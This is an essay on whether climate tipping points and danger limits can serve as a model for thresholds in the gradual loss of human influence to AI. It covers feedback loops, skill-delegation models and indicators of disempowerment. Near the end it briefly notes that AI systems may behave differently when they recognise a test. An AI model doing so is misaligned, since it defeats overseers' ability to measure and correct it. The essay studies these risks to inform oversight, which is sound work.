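# Differences between physical climate thresholds and the gradual loss of human influence to AI

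## Why compare AI disempowerment with a climate threshold?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. Firms, governments and private people hand over tasks and decisions to AI systems one at a time, mostly for sensible reasons, and the danger comes from the combined effect. This differs from a more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which one very capable system escapes its makers' control and takes over.

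Like the gradual loss of human influence to AI, climate change builds up through small steps. No single car journey measurably warms the planet, but emissions add up, and past a certain level of warming some consequences become very hard to undo. Governments have responded partly by naming thresholds, such as 1.5 °C or 2 °C of warming. AI policy might be able to do the same by finding the level of dependence on AI beyond which people could not win their influence back, and agreeing to stay below it. Whether this would work depends on how alike the two cases are and on what "threshold" means, because climate policy uses the word for two quite different things.

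### Tipping points and danger limits

A tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which change in a system sustains itself and is hard to reverse. Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth System Tipping Points*, add that the change must have substantial and widespread effects. A tipping point is a property of the physical system, so people didn't choose it and can't change it by agreement. The control variable is the quantity whose rise pushes a system towards its tipping point. For most of the climate system, this is global mean temperature, expressed as degrees of warming since pre-industrial times.

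The Greenland ice sheet, a well-studied case, holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres. As its surface melts, it sinks into warmer air at lower altitudes and melts faster. Below a critical height, the ice sheet keeps shrinking even if global warming stops or reverses, though the collapse would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, have high confidence that Greenland has a tipping point, but not in its exact temperature, which they place between 0.8 and 3.4 °C of global warming. The world has already warmed by about 1.4 °C, so it may have passed the tipping point or still be well short of it.

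Newer modelling has not closed that gap. In *Hysteresis of the Greenland ice sheet from the Last Glacial Maximum*, Gutiérrez-González, Robinson and colleagues (2026) warmed a simulated ice sheet over as much as 1.6 million model years, slowly enough for the ice to keep pace with the temperature. The sheet tipped at between 1.2 and 1.8 °C of warming. Those figures are for summer air temperature around Greenland relative to the 1958 to 2001 average, so they are not directly comparable with the global ones. Earlier simulations, which do use global temperature, gave thresholds of 1.6 to 3.1 °C, and Gutiérrez-González and colleagues still call the precise value highly uncertain. Their model also shows hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change takes more than returning to the conditions in which it began.

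A danger limit is a level that people agree not to exceed. In the best-known example, the Paris Agreement of 2015, world leaders promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and preferably below 1.5 °C, according to Live Science's *Global warming is forcing Earth's systems toward 'doom loop' tipping points*. Scientific evidence informs such a limit but cannot settle it, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Other fields have made that decision explicitly. Abrams and colleagues point out that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, and that engineers design nuclear facilities to cope with hazards on a 1-in-10,000 basis. They note that there is no precise, globally agreed level of acceptable risk for the climate.

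A danger limit can therefore differ from a physical tipping point. Live Science cites 2025 research which proposed that even 1.5 °C is too warm for the polar ice sheets. If so, governments could meet their 1.5 °C target and still lose the Greenland ice sheet. BusinessWorld reported that scientists warned against confusing policy benchmarks with precise thresholds, since the risk of tipping rises with each fraction of a degree. Anyone who proposes a threshold for AI has to say whether they mean a tipping point to be discovered or a danger limit to be negotiated.

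### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry about AI. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures now serve human wants fairly well, but not automatically. People keep them doing so explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, which is easier to overlook. Institutions run on human labour and thought, so an institution that fails people badly enough damages itself.

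The economy shows how the implicit part works. For over a century, about 60% of the United States' national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People can reliably buy a cup of coffee because they have money, which they get mainly by doing work that somebody will pay for. If AI systems do the work instead, then by default the money stops flowing to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to government, arguing that a state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' wages has little incentive to ensure that those citizens are represented.

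Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the process would spread and that people might fail to stop it. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that let AI systems act freely. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. The three domains are also connected, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on shaping law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Eventually, people would no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss "effectively irreversible" and class it as an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

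The gradual disempowerment thesis depends heavily on the premise that institutions have served people largely because they needed them. But rich societies look after pensioners and small children, who do little paid work, because of law, affection and habit. If those motives are strong enough, people might keep their standing after they stop being useful. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the workers who support pensioners also vote, strike and pay taxes, so pensioners live in a society that still depends on people in general. No historical case can decide between the two views, since even the most brutal regimes relied on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen it missing. Their thesis is best treated as a forecast from a plausible mechanism.

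The forecast has two versions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, the milder version, people may stay comfortable or grow richer through investments and government payments, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. A threshold is harder to identify in the milder version because the economy would be growing throughout, and no single year would stand out as the one in which people lost their influence.

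### The comparison with greenhouse gases

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws the climate comparison directly. She distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, which she defends, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

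She illustrates this with a fictional world in 2040. Forged images and tailored propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Researchers usually classify such harms as social or ethical risks, separate from extinction risks. She argues that this separation hides how the harms reinforce one another.

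Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions. Each emission seems minor, she writes, yet together emissions change the Earth's climate in ways that may be irreversible. She also compares it to the build-up of nuclear weapons, where each addition slightly raises the risk of a catastrophic war. To support the argument that catastrophe can come from accumulation, one clear case of small causes adding up to a large and lasting effect is enough, and climate change is such a case.

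But Kasirzadeh also writes of AI risks "surpassing critical thresholds", which is a stronger claim. Greenland's threshold has a physical mechanism and a range in degrees. For AI, she says that setting a threshold would require an assessment of how likely and how severe the risks are, historical precedents, agreement among experts from several fields, and regular updating as conditions change. She leaves the evaluation of such thresholds to other work. That is reasonable for a paper about causal pathways, but policy would have to use the part of the analogy she leaves open. The requirement for historical precedents already looks doubtful, because there are few to learn from if nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions could do without people.

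Her catastrophe also differs from the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* because it requires a shock to an already weakened system. The closest climate equivalent is what Abrams and colleagues call noise-induced tipping, in which a random extreme, such as a marine heatwave over a stressed coral reef, tips a system even though average conditions might have been tolerable. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss that requires no shock. Human influence could decline through ordinary business and politics until none is left. The idea of a threshold matters more in that account, because no visible event would mark the loss.

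### Three jobs for a threshold

What is that work? A climate threshold has three jobs, and a proposal to borrow one for AI may be after any of them.

The comparison can help define when a gradual loss of human influence becomes a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in sum. A gradual loss has no such event, so the catastrophe has to be distinguished from the bad years before it in some other way. For Greenland's ice sheet, the tipping point marks the difference. The sheet can recover after a hot summer melts a great deal of ice, but warming that stays past the tipping point commits it to collapse, even if the last of the ice takes thousands of years to melt. Milkoreit and Willcock treat thresholds as moments of commitment in this sense. The equivalent for AI would separate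 heavy dependence that people could still reverse from dependence that they could not.

The second purpose is to warn, which requires a threshold that people can see coming. They need to know where they are, roughly where the threshold is, and whether they have enough time to act before reaching it. Climate scientists have a measurement of current warming, 1.4 °C, and an estimated range for the threshold. Some systems can also show warning signs. When pressure rises slowly and the system behaves regularly, its fluctuations can change in recognisable ways as the tipping point approaches. Abrams and colleagues report that researchers have found such signals in data from Greenland. Early warning matters because, according to Live Science, the threshold for the ice sheets is unlikely to become apparent until after the world has crossed it. By then it is too late for prevention at that ice sheet,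 and governments can only prepare for the consequences.

The third purpose of the comparison is to give rivals a reason to stop. A country that burns coal keeps the benefit and shares the warming with everyone else. A company that holds back from AI loses customers to one that does not. In both cases, each party may want everyone to show restraint but still lose out by doing so alone. A threshold could change these incentives in two ways. If the parties believe that a tipping point lies ahead and that crossing it would hurt them all badly enough, they have little to gain from winning the race. If they have agreed on a danger limit, each can see who is breaking the agreement and respond. Neither effect is certain even for the climate. Milkoreit and Willcock caution that tipping points may instead provoke short-term competition, such as nationalism and resource grabs.

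A threshold can do one of these jobs and fail at another. If historians could identify the point of no return for human influence only fifty years afterwards, that threshold would define the catastrophe but be identified too late to serve as a warning. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour defines no disaster, since the physics of cars doesn't change at that speed, but it coordinates drivers because they all know the number and the police can measure their speed. A single verdict on whether disempowerment is like climate change would therefore be of little use, because the answer may differ from job to job.

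### When a difference breaks an analogy

The comparison is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of such arguments. Two things are alike in certain known respects, and the first has a further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. Here the first thing is the climate, the second is a society adopting AI, and the further feature is that a threshold can serve a given purpose.

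The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced the terms "positive analogy" and "negative analogy" in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on them in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities. For climate and AI, it would include the many small steps, the large number of people taking them, and the difficulty of going back. The negative analogy is the list of known differences. One difference is that a company might change its behaviour because someone is measuring it, while ice does not.

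Counting similarities and differences is not enough to judge an analogy, because some of them have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. Differences can be just as irrelevant to a conclusion as this similarity is.

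Hesse's remedy was to set three conditions for an acceptable analogy. The two things must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries from the first to the second, and the second must not be known to lack any essential property of the first. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by analogy with the flow of a fluid. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable once heat turned out not to be conserved.

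The word "essential" is difficult to apply here because whether a difference matters depends on what one is trying to infer. A box has one more dimension than a rectangle, which looks like an essential difference, yet the rectangle is still a good guide to the box on some questions. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

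Paul Bartha's 2010 account starts from that point. He holds that a good analogical argument meets two conditions. First, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature in the first case, which he calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second case, meaning that there is no critical disanalogy between the two. For the rectangle, the connection is the proof that the square is best. To test the analogy, one lists the concepts and assumptions used in the proof and checks whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions, ignoring all other differences between rectangles and boxes.

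Bartha's question is whether a conclusion is plausible. A policy tool raises one more, since people can sometimes repair a tool that does not fit. Putting the two together gives a test for any difference between climate and AI:

1. Name the job, and state what it is about a climate threshold that lets it do that job.
2. Ask whether the difference removes or weakens that element in the case of AI. If it does neither, the difference is irrelevant to the job, however striking it may be.
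3. If it does, ask whether something else could supply what is missing.

A difference between climate change and AI disempowerment is a fatal disanalogy for a particular use of a threshold if it removes something that use depends on and no workable substitute exists. It is manageable if good design can compensate for what is lost.

*Donoghue v. Stevenson*, decided in 1932, is a legal example from outside AI. A consumer had fallen ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, and the House of Lords held the manufacturer liable. The rule was meant to make manufacturers answer for harm that only their own care could prevent. It could do this because the manufacturer could foresee the harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the product before using it.

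A firm of engineers later repaired a lift negligently, and the lift collapsed. The case involved repairing a lift, not manufacturing a drink, but the two facts still held, so in 1941 a court extended the rule to the engineers. A court did not apply the rule when a defective crane injured a workman. A crane seems no less like ginger beer than a lift does, but the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Someone other than the maker could therefore have prevented the accident, so one of the two facts was missing, and no rewording could restore it.

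If the workman could have checked the hook and the cable but not the inside of a sealed gearbox, his chance to inspect would weaken the rule but not defeat it. The difference would be manageable, because a court could repair the rule by holding the maker responsible only for hidden faults. If the aim were instead to compensate everyone injured by a machine, what the workman knew would hardly matter.

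The test should also compare AI with real climate thresholds, which are known only roughly. Greenland's tipping point could lie anywhere in a range 2.6 °C wide, and the ice sheet may already have passed it. So the fact that nobody knows where the threshold for human influence lies does not by itself count against the comparison. It would be a more serious problem if nobody could say which quantity has to rise for people to reach that threshold.

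## Does disempowerment have anything like a temperature or a tipping point?

The simplest model of a tipping point fits on one line:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

The state of the system is x, the outside pressure on it is h, and dx/dt is how fast the state changes. The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero, which with no pressure (h = 0) happens at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because the system drifts back after a small push. The state at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys.

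Suppose the system starts in the lower valley, at x = −1, and h rises slowly. By the time h reaches 0.38, the resting state has risen only to about −0.63, while the ridge has moved down to about −0.52. At h ≈ 0.385 the two meet and the lower resting state disappears, so x climbs to the only one left, at about 1.15. The last 0.005 increase in h moves x by almost 1.8, compared with 0.37 for the first 0.38.

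Easing the pressure back to 0.38 does not undo the jump, and neither does removing the pressure altogether, since the system settles at 1 when h = 0. It returns to the lower state only when h falls below −0.385, which takes as hard a push in the opposite direction as the one that tipped it. This is hysteresis, which the Greenland simulations also showed. Mathematicians call the points where a stable state vanishes "folds".

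A system near a fold also recovers more slowly from small disturbances. At h = 0, a small disturbance around the lower state fades at a rate of 2 per unit of time. At h = 0.38, the rate is about 0.19, roughly a tenth as fast. Climate scientists search data for this slowing as an early warning.

The equation has a control variable (h), a reinforcing feedback (the x term, which amplifies change) and persistence (the gap between 0.385 and −0.385). In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) apply similar criteria to real systems, reserving the term "tipping point" for changes that combine reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. They note that smartphones spread through network effects and locked people in, but without a sharp threshold.

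A feedback loop can do serious damage without being strong enough to create a tipping point. According to figures from Abrams and colleagues, 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker water then adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C. That extra warmth melts more ice, which adds a smaller amount of warming again. If the proportion stays the same, total warming levels off at between 1.4 and 2 °C. A change runs away only if each unit of it produces at least one more unit.

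### Measuring influence

AI use is the easiest thing to measure, but heavy use can leave people with more influence or less. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code. People there have not necessarily lost anything important, and many would welcome the change. Formal power is no better a measure, because someone whose AI gives them a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons isn't particularly empowered.

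Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific indicators. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the power of ordinary democratic mechanisms to change outcomes.

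Most of these could go wrong in either direction:

| Indicator | How it could rise without a loss of influence | How it could miss a loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income | The public might own the AI systems and decide how to spend the proceeds | People might keep their wages while approving decisions they don't understand |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Directors might still set the goals and reverse bad decisions | Managers might sign every decision and change none |
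| Share of popular content that AI produces | People might be using AI to carry out their own ideas | Human artists might be working to please recommendation algorithms |
| Complexity of legislation | Laws also grow to close loopholes | A short, clear law helps little if only AI systems interpret it |

The power of democratic mechanisms to change outcomes is the closest indicator of human influence. It is also the hardest to measure, because that requires working out what would have happened if people had voted differently.

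The forum post suggests looking at people's relationship to the system instead. There would be three signs of disempowerment: people can no longer predict the important things the system does, they say they feel disempowered, and they "rubber-stamp" AI decisions. An auditor could test for rubber-stamping by slipping in cases that a human overseer ought to flag and counting how many get through. A comment under the post points out that such a test would mostly catch failures that someone had thought of in advance. It would also overlook institutional reasons for inaction, such as when an organisation ignores a problem its staff have noticed because it fears legal liability.

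These tests examine one person or one office at a time, and it is unclear how to combine their results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, separates disempowerment in particular situations from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human influence as a whole on a scale from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong influence, but only as conceptual shorthand. A score would depend on value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, whereas people with opposite politics can agree on a temperature reading. The score also wouldn't show how influence is divided among people, so a country where everyone has a modest say might score the same as one where a few people run everything.

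The model requires both the state of the system, x, and the pressure on it, h, which is the control variable. Even a perfect index of human influence would measure only x. For Greenland, that would be like knowing how much ice is left but not the temperature. The most plausible candidate for h is AI's advantage over people, meaning how much better or more cheaply it does the work that institutions need.

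### Models in which skill tips over

Several researchers have built models with a pressure of this kind, though the tipping point in these models is in human skill. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) describe a population in which people choose between working alone and working with AI. The benefit of working alone depends on skill, which grows with practice and fades without it. Working with AI brings a fixed benefit, minus a penalty that grows as more people use AI and their output becomes more alike. People tend to copy others who are doing better.

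The control variable is the fixed benefit of AI, on a scale where a fully skilled person working alone earns 1. As the benefit rises, most people keep working alone until it reaches about 0.925, when the population jumps to high AI use and low skill. The jump reverses only if the benefit falls to about 0.325. This is the same kind of loop as in the one-line equation, with a fold at each end.

But the loop exists only if skill loss pulls people towards AI more strongly than the penalty for sameness pushes them away. The difference must be more than 0.016, to allow for people who switch at random. In the main example, the pull has a strength of 1 and the penalty has a strength of 0.25. If the penalty there were above 0.984, AI use would rise smoothly, with no tipping point. Frigerio and colleagues also find that more varied AI output, which sounds healthy, can make high use harder to reverse,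 because it weakens the penalty that discourages people from using AI.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show where the second stable state comes from. They first suppose that a person delegates a fixed share p of their tasks. Skill then settles at a single level:

skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Full skill is 1, and Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. If Δ is 2, someone who delegates half their tasks ends up with a third of full skill. That loss is large, but it has no tipping point because in the model they regain full skill if they stop delegating.

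The model behaves differently when people delegate more because AI is outperforming them. Less practice lowers their skill, which makes AI look better still. This feedback creates two stable outcomes, one with high skill and little delegation and the other with low skill and heavy delegation. Where a person ends up depends on their initial skill and reliance as well as on how good the AI is. A beginner may slide into dependence at a level of AI ability that leaves an expert unharmed, so even this small model has no single threshold in AI ability that applies to everyone. Results can also improve at first and later fall below what the person would have achieved without AI, so good early results would be a misleading sign of safety.

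Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and estimate a numerical threshold. They measure AI capability as a fraction of expert human performance and find that human capability in their simulations drops most steeply when AI reaches about 0.85. With AI at 0.95, human capability ends up at 0.045 out of 1. They give GPT-4 (March 2023) an average score of 0.86 across tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) a score of 0.96. If the threshold and the scores are both right, the world passed the threshold more than three years ago and the collapse is still under way. It seems more likely that exam results are a poor measure of the pressure to delegate, since a system can pass the bar exam long before law firms can hand it most of their work.

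In the underlying equations, the skilled state stays stable until AI fully matches people, at 1, so 0.85 is not a fold (a point where a stable state disappears) either. Simulated people tip earlier because random fluctuations push them out of the skilled state, and the point where the change is steepest moves between 0.82 and 0.92 as the assumptions vary.

These models show that a fold can arise from ordinary behaviour, without any hostile AI or careless user, but not that human influence over institutions has one. Skill is one of several sources of influence. Pilots who can no longer fly by hand can still vote, and a population of excellent mathematicians could lose its bargaining power if nobody needed to pay for mathematics.

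### Loops between the economy, culture and the state

Any reinforcing feedback in the loss of human influence would have to run through institutions. Kulveit and colleagues describe links in every direction between the economy, culture and the state. Companies lobby governments and fund campaigns, and governments decide which contracts are enforceable and who can own what. Companies also shape culture through advertising and by buying media outlets, and those with heavy investments in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Culture affects the state through votes and the economy through reputation, since a widely despised industry may struggle to hire. Governments influence culture through school curricula and laws on expression.

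Profits from replacing staff with AI pay for lobbying and persuasion, which lead to further replacement. Each round also weakens the opposition, because former employees have less money to spend on resisting it.

The loop could also start in culture, which *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls the entry point because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. On this account, a distorted culture produces distorted politics, then bad economic regulation, then faster AI adoption, which distorts culture further. As evidence that this has begun, the paper says recommendation algorithms have already shifted election outcomes and eroded trust in institutions. Its only support for this sweeping claim is a single work from 2014, which predates much of the decade it covers.

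One objection is that the links between institutions also keep them in check. States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same links can carry harmful influence just as well. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to sway both policy and public attitudes.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one institution to correct another can shift the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to answer to their people. The economic remedy makes everyone's position depend on politics, just as AI is reducing the state's need for people in other ways too.

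This is a good reply to the claim that checks and balances will solve the problem. It is weaker evidence for a tipping point, because it does not show that any loop is strong enough to sustain its own growth. If a 10% rise in AI profits led, through lobbying and looser rules, to a further 12% rise, growth would continue, but if it led to only a further 2%, the effect would soon die out. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong the loops are, and they list the location of "key thresholds or tipping points" as an open research question. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated the question as a research priority, adding that even within the military, gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it.

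### How societies tip

*Social tipping processes for sustainability* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2020) compares social change directly with climate tipping, with the aim of learning how societies might tip quickly towards cutting emissions. It lists four differences between social and climate tipping, drawn from a literature review and a workshop held in Cologne in June 2018. At the workshop, 25 experts from the climate and social sciences split into mixed groups, worked out separately how social tipping happens, compared their answers and then repeated the exercise. The four differences therefore reflect what specialists agree on rather than measurements.

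The most important difference is that people, unlike ice sheets, can foresee a change, plan for it and organise against it. According to Winkelmann and colleagues, people can also create new feedbacks that speed up or slow down a change even after it has passed a tipping point.

Social networks also differ from natural ones because people can deliberately add new parts to them by founding an organisation, starting a movement or writing a law. People can also influence one another through shared norms without ever meeting.

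Social tipping is also usually faster than climate tipping, taking months to decades rather than years to millennia. An ice sheet has been in the same place for thousands of years, whereas the conditions for a social tipping point can appear and disappear. A threshold estimated for a society in 2026 might therefore not exist by 2030.

The last difference, complexity, bears most directly on whether disempowerment has anything like a temperature. Many things affect an ice sheet, including local air temperature, precipitation and ocean heat, but scientists can often translate them into global mean temperature. Social tipping rarely has such a common measure. Attitudes to smoking, for example, changed through some combination of policy, taxes, advertising, social pressure and personal preference. One exception is work by Centola, cited by Winkelmann and colleagues, in which a committed minority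 of 20 to 30% could be enough to tip a whole group. But that work concerned social conventions, where every member faces the same choice. On larger questions, such as why civilisations collapsed, scholars agree that there were several causes but disagree about how much each contributed.

Disempowerment resembles the collapse of a civilisation more than the spread of a convention. There is no way to convert AI's share of lobbying and its share of popular songs into a single measure of influence. Winkelmann and colleagues deliberately define social tipping without a single driving parameter, and they do not expect always to find one indicator with a well-defined threshold.

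### Would people push back?

If agency is the biggest difference between a society and an ice sheet, a forecast of disempowerment should include it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios leave it out. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, he says, include only feedback that reinforces the danger, and so describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes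 a single worldwide slide less likely.

His objection matters even more for a threshold than for the general forecast. In the one-line equation, the −x³ term restrains the system. Without it, there would be no stable states and therefore no tipping point, only growth without limit in one direction or the other. A tipping point is where reinforcing feedback overtakes restraining feedback, so finding it requires studying both.

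Resistance can also grow quickly. In autumn 2018, about 5% of Germans named the environment as an important problem for the country. A year later, after mass protests by the student movement Fridays for Future, the figure was between 40 and 60%, and Germany then passed its first federal climate law. After the pandemic began, Winkelmann and colleagues could not tell whether climate change would stay on the political agenda.

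Jedlička's charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, and argue that a state with AI-run security forces could predict unrest and suppress it. Jedlička knows this passage but considers it peripheral. He also concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so his historical examples show that people resist but not whether their resistance is strong enough.

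The essay *Disempowerment spirals* offers a reply to Jedlička, though it does not mention him. It describes a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each success leaves the city less able to stop the next one. The essay divides the ability to respond into noticing a problem and working out what to do, carrying out the response, and getting people to act together. A threat that erodes any of these makes itself harder to stop.

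AI could plausibly affect all of them. People who rely on AI systems for news and analysis might be slow to notice that those systems were misleading them. Strikes would stop working if AI meant that employers no longer needed the strikers. Tailored propaganda could make it harder for opponents to find common ground. Gradual losses might also get too little attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments rush relief to visibly collapsing industries but neglect the slower decline of people's role in the economy.

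The two positions are closer than they look. Jedlička accepts that societies might not correct themselves when AI is cognitively superior to people, and he thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. According to the essay, people may well get a threat under control if they act early. Both views are consistent with resistance that is strong at first and weakens as dependence grows. The threshold would then be the point where people's remaining power falls below what they need to contain the problem. However, both amounts keep changing, and there is no unit for measuring either.

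The spiral also gives a reason to expect persistence, the last requirement for a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues point out that a collapsed power grid stays down until repair crews fix it. The collapse is persistent because the grid will not restart by itself, but outsiders can still reverse it. A company or a country that had lost control of its AI systems might get outside help in the same way. If the loss were worldwide, there would be no outsiders to help. The claim that disempowerment is irreversible therefore depends heavily on its being global, which makes Jedlička's point about diverging countries important. Countries that kept people in charge could help the others recover. They could also fall behind economically and lose the means to help, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

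### The dispute over the term "tipping point"

Some climate thresholds are imprecise too. According to Abrams and colleagues, how much clearing the Amazon rainforest can withstand before it dies back depends on regional temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire, so the commonly cited threshold of 40% is not fixed. Depending on these conditions, the forest might collapse after losing a fifth of its trees or survive the loss of half. A level of clearing that is safe today may therefore become dangerous as the climate warms.

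Some researchers think the term "tipping point" does more harm than good. Critics complain that it is vague, that people apply it to changes that do not really tip, and that it is hard to turn into policy when nobody can locate the threshold. In *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*, Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026) object that much work on societal tipping assumes predictable pathways and overlooks how open-ended social change is. The work they cite in support includes two 2025 papers by Kopp and colleagues.

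Abrams and colleagues defend the term, arguing that a threshold that depends on several variables is still a threshold and that people often act on imprecise information. Having several variables also gives people more than one way to reduce the risk. For example, Brazil can make the Amazon safer by slowing deforestation even if global warming continues.

That defence works well for the Amazon because ecologists know what the dimensions are. They can measure cleared land in hectares, rainfall in millimetres and carbon dioxide in parts per million, then argue about where the threshold surface lies. For AI, researchers still disagree about which dimensions to use, and this weakens the climate comparison far more than an uncertain threshold does.

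Smith and colleagues say that societies often do not move from one stable state to another, because the society itself keeps changing. If so, the picture of two valleys may be wrong for disempowerment, because there may be no second stable state. They propose studying "criticality" instead, meaning the degree to which a society is susceptible to tipping at a given time. They intend this measure for cases where a single threshold is undefinable, unknown or unknowable. It keeps the useful idea that a society can be close to tipping, but applying it to AI would require estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

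### Defining the loss and seeing it coming

Disempowerment can be defined without anything like a temperature. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This definition marks the same boundary as the fold without giving a level of h. Some cases would be hard to classify, and people would disagree about what counts as "realistic" or "meaningful". But ecologists can say what it means for a rainforest to die back without knowing how much clearing would cause it, and disempowerment can likewise be defined without knowing what would cause it.

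Under this definition, the catastrophe also comes earlier than one might expect. People could pass the point of no return while most still had jobs and votes, if they could no longer reverse the trend. *Disempowerment spirals* similarly notes that, for threats in general, the critical threshold typically comes well before the worst harm, and observers usually can't say exactly when a system passed it.

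Without a measured pressure or an estimate of how strong the loops are, nobody can say how close a society is to the threshold, whereas climate scientists can roughly do so for Greenland. Statistical warning signs may not help either, since Abrams and colleagues note that the usual slowing does not appear before tipping caused by random shocks or by pressure that rises too fast.

Slow recovery could still be worth looking for, because an observer can see it without knowing h. Institutions could create small disturbances on purpose. A tax office might switch off its AI systems for a week each year and record how long its staff take to decide cases correctly without them. A ministry could reverse one automated policy and count the weeks until the change took effect. If those times kept getting longer, people would be losing the ability to go back, although nobody could say how much of it was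 left. An office that knew the date of the test could also prepare for it and distort the result.

No one has shown that such drills would predict a society's point of no return, so they would be a much cruder measure than a thermometer. But the drills might also be useful in themselves. In the model by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures leave people with 2.7 times as much capability, because they have to practise while the system is down.

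## What happens to a threshold when AI systems and companies can respond to it?

Publishing or revising an estimate of Greenland's tipping point does not change the temperature at which the ice will tip, even if the estimate is badly wrong. But a company can read a published limit and find the cheapest way to stay within it, and an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Both are examples of strategic adaptation, in which a person, organisation or AI system changes its behaviour because someone is measuring or limiting it.

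Emitters respond strategically to climate policy too. They lobby for weak targets, and some misreport their emissions. Forecasts of warming also affect how much the world warms, since they are one reason governments cut emissions. These human responses can change how fast the world warms, but they don't change the temperature at which an ice sheet tips.

Climate scientists can detect unreported emissions by sampling the air. CFC-11, a gas that factories once used to make foam, destroys ozone and traps heat, and countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018, atmospheric scientists found that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

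Researchers can measure greenhouse gases by sampling the air, but they have not agreed on indicators for human influence. Many of the candidate indicators come from records that companies keep about themselves.

### Goodhart's law

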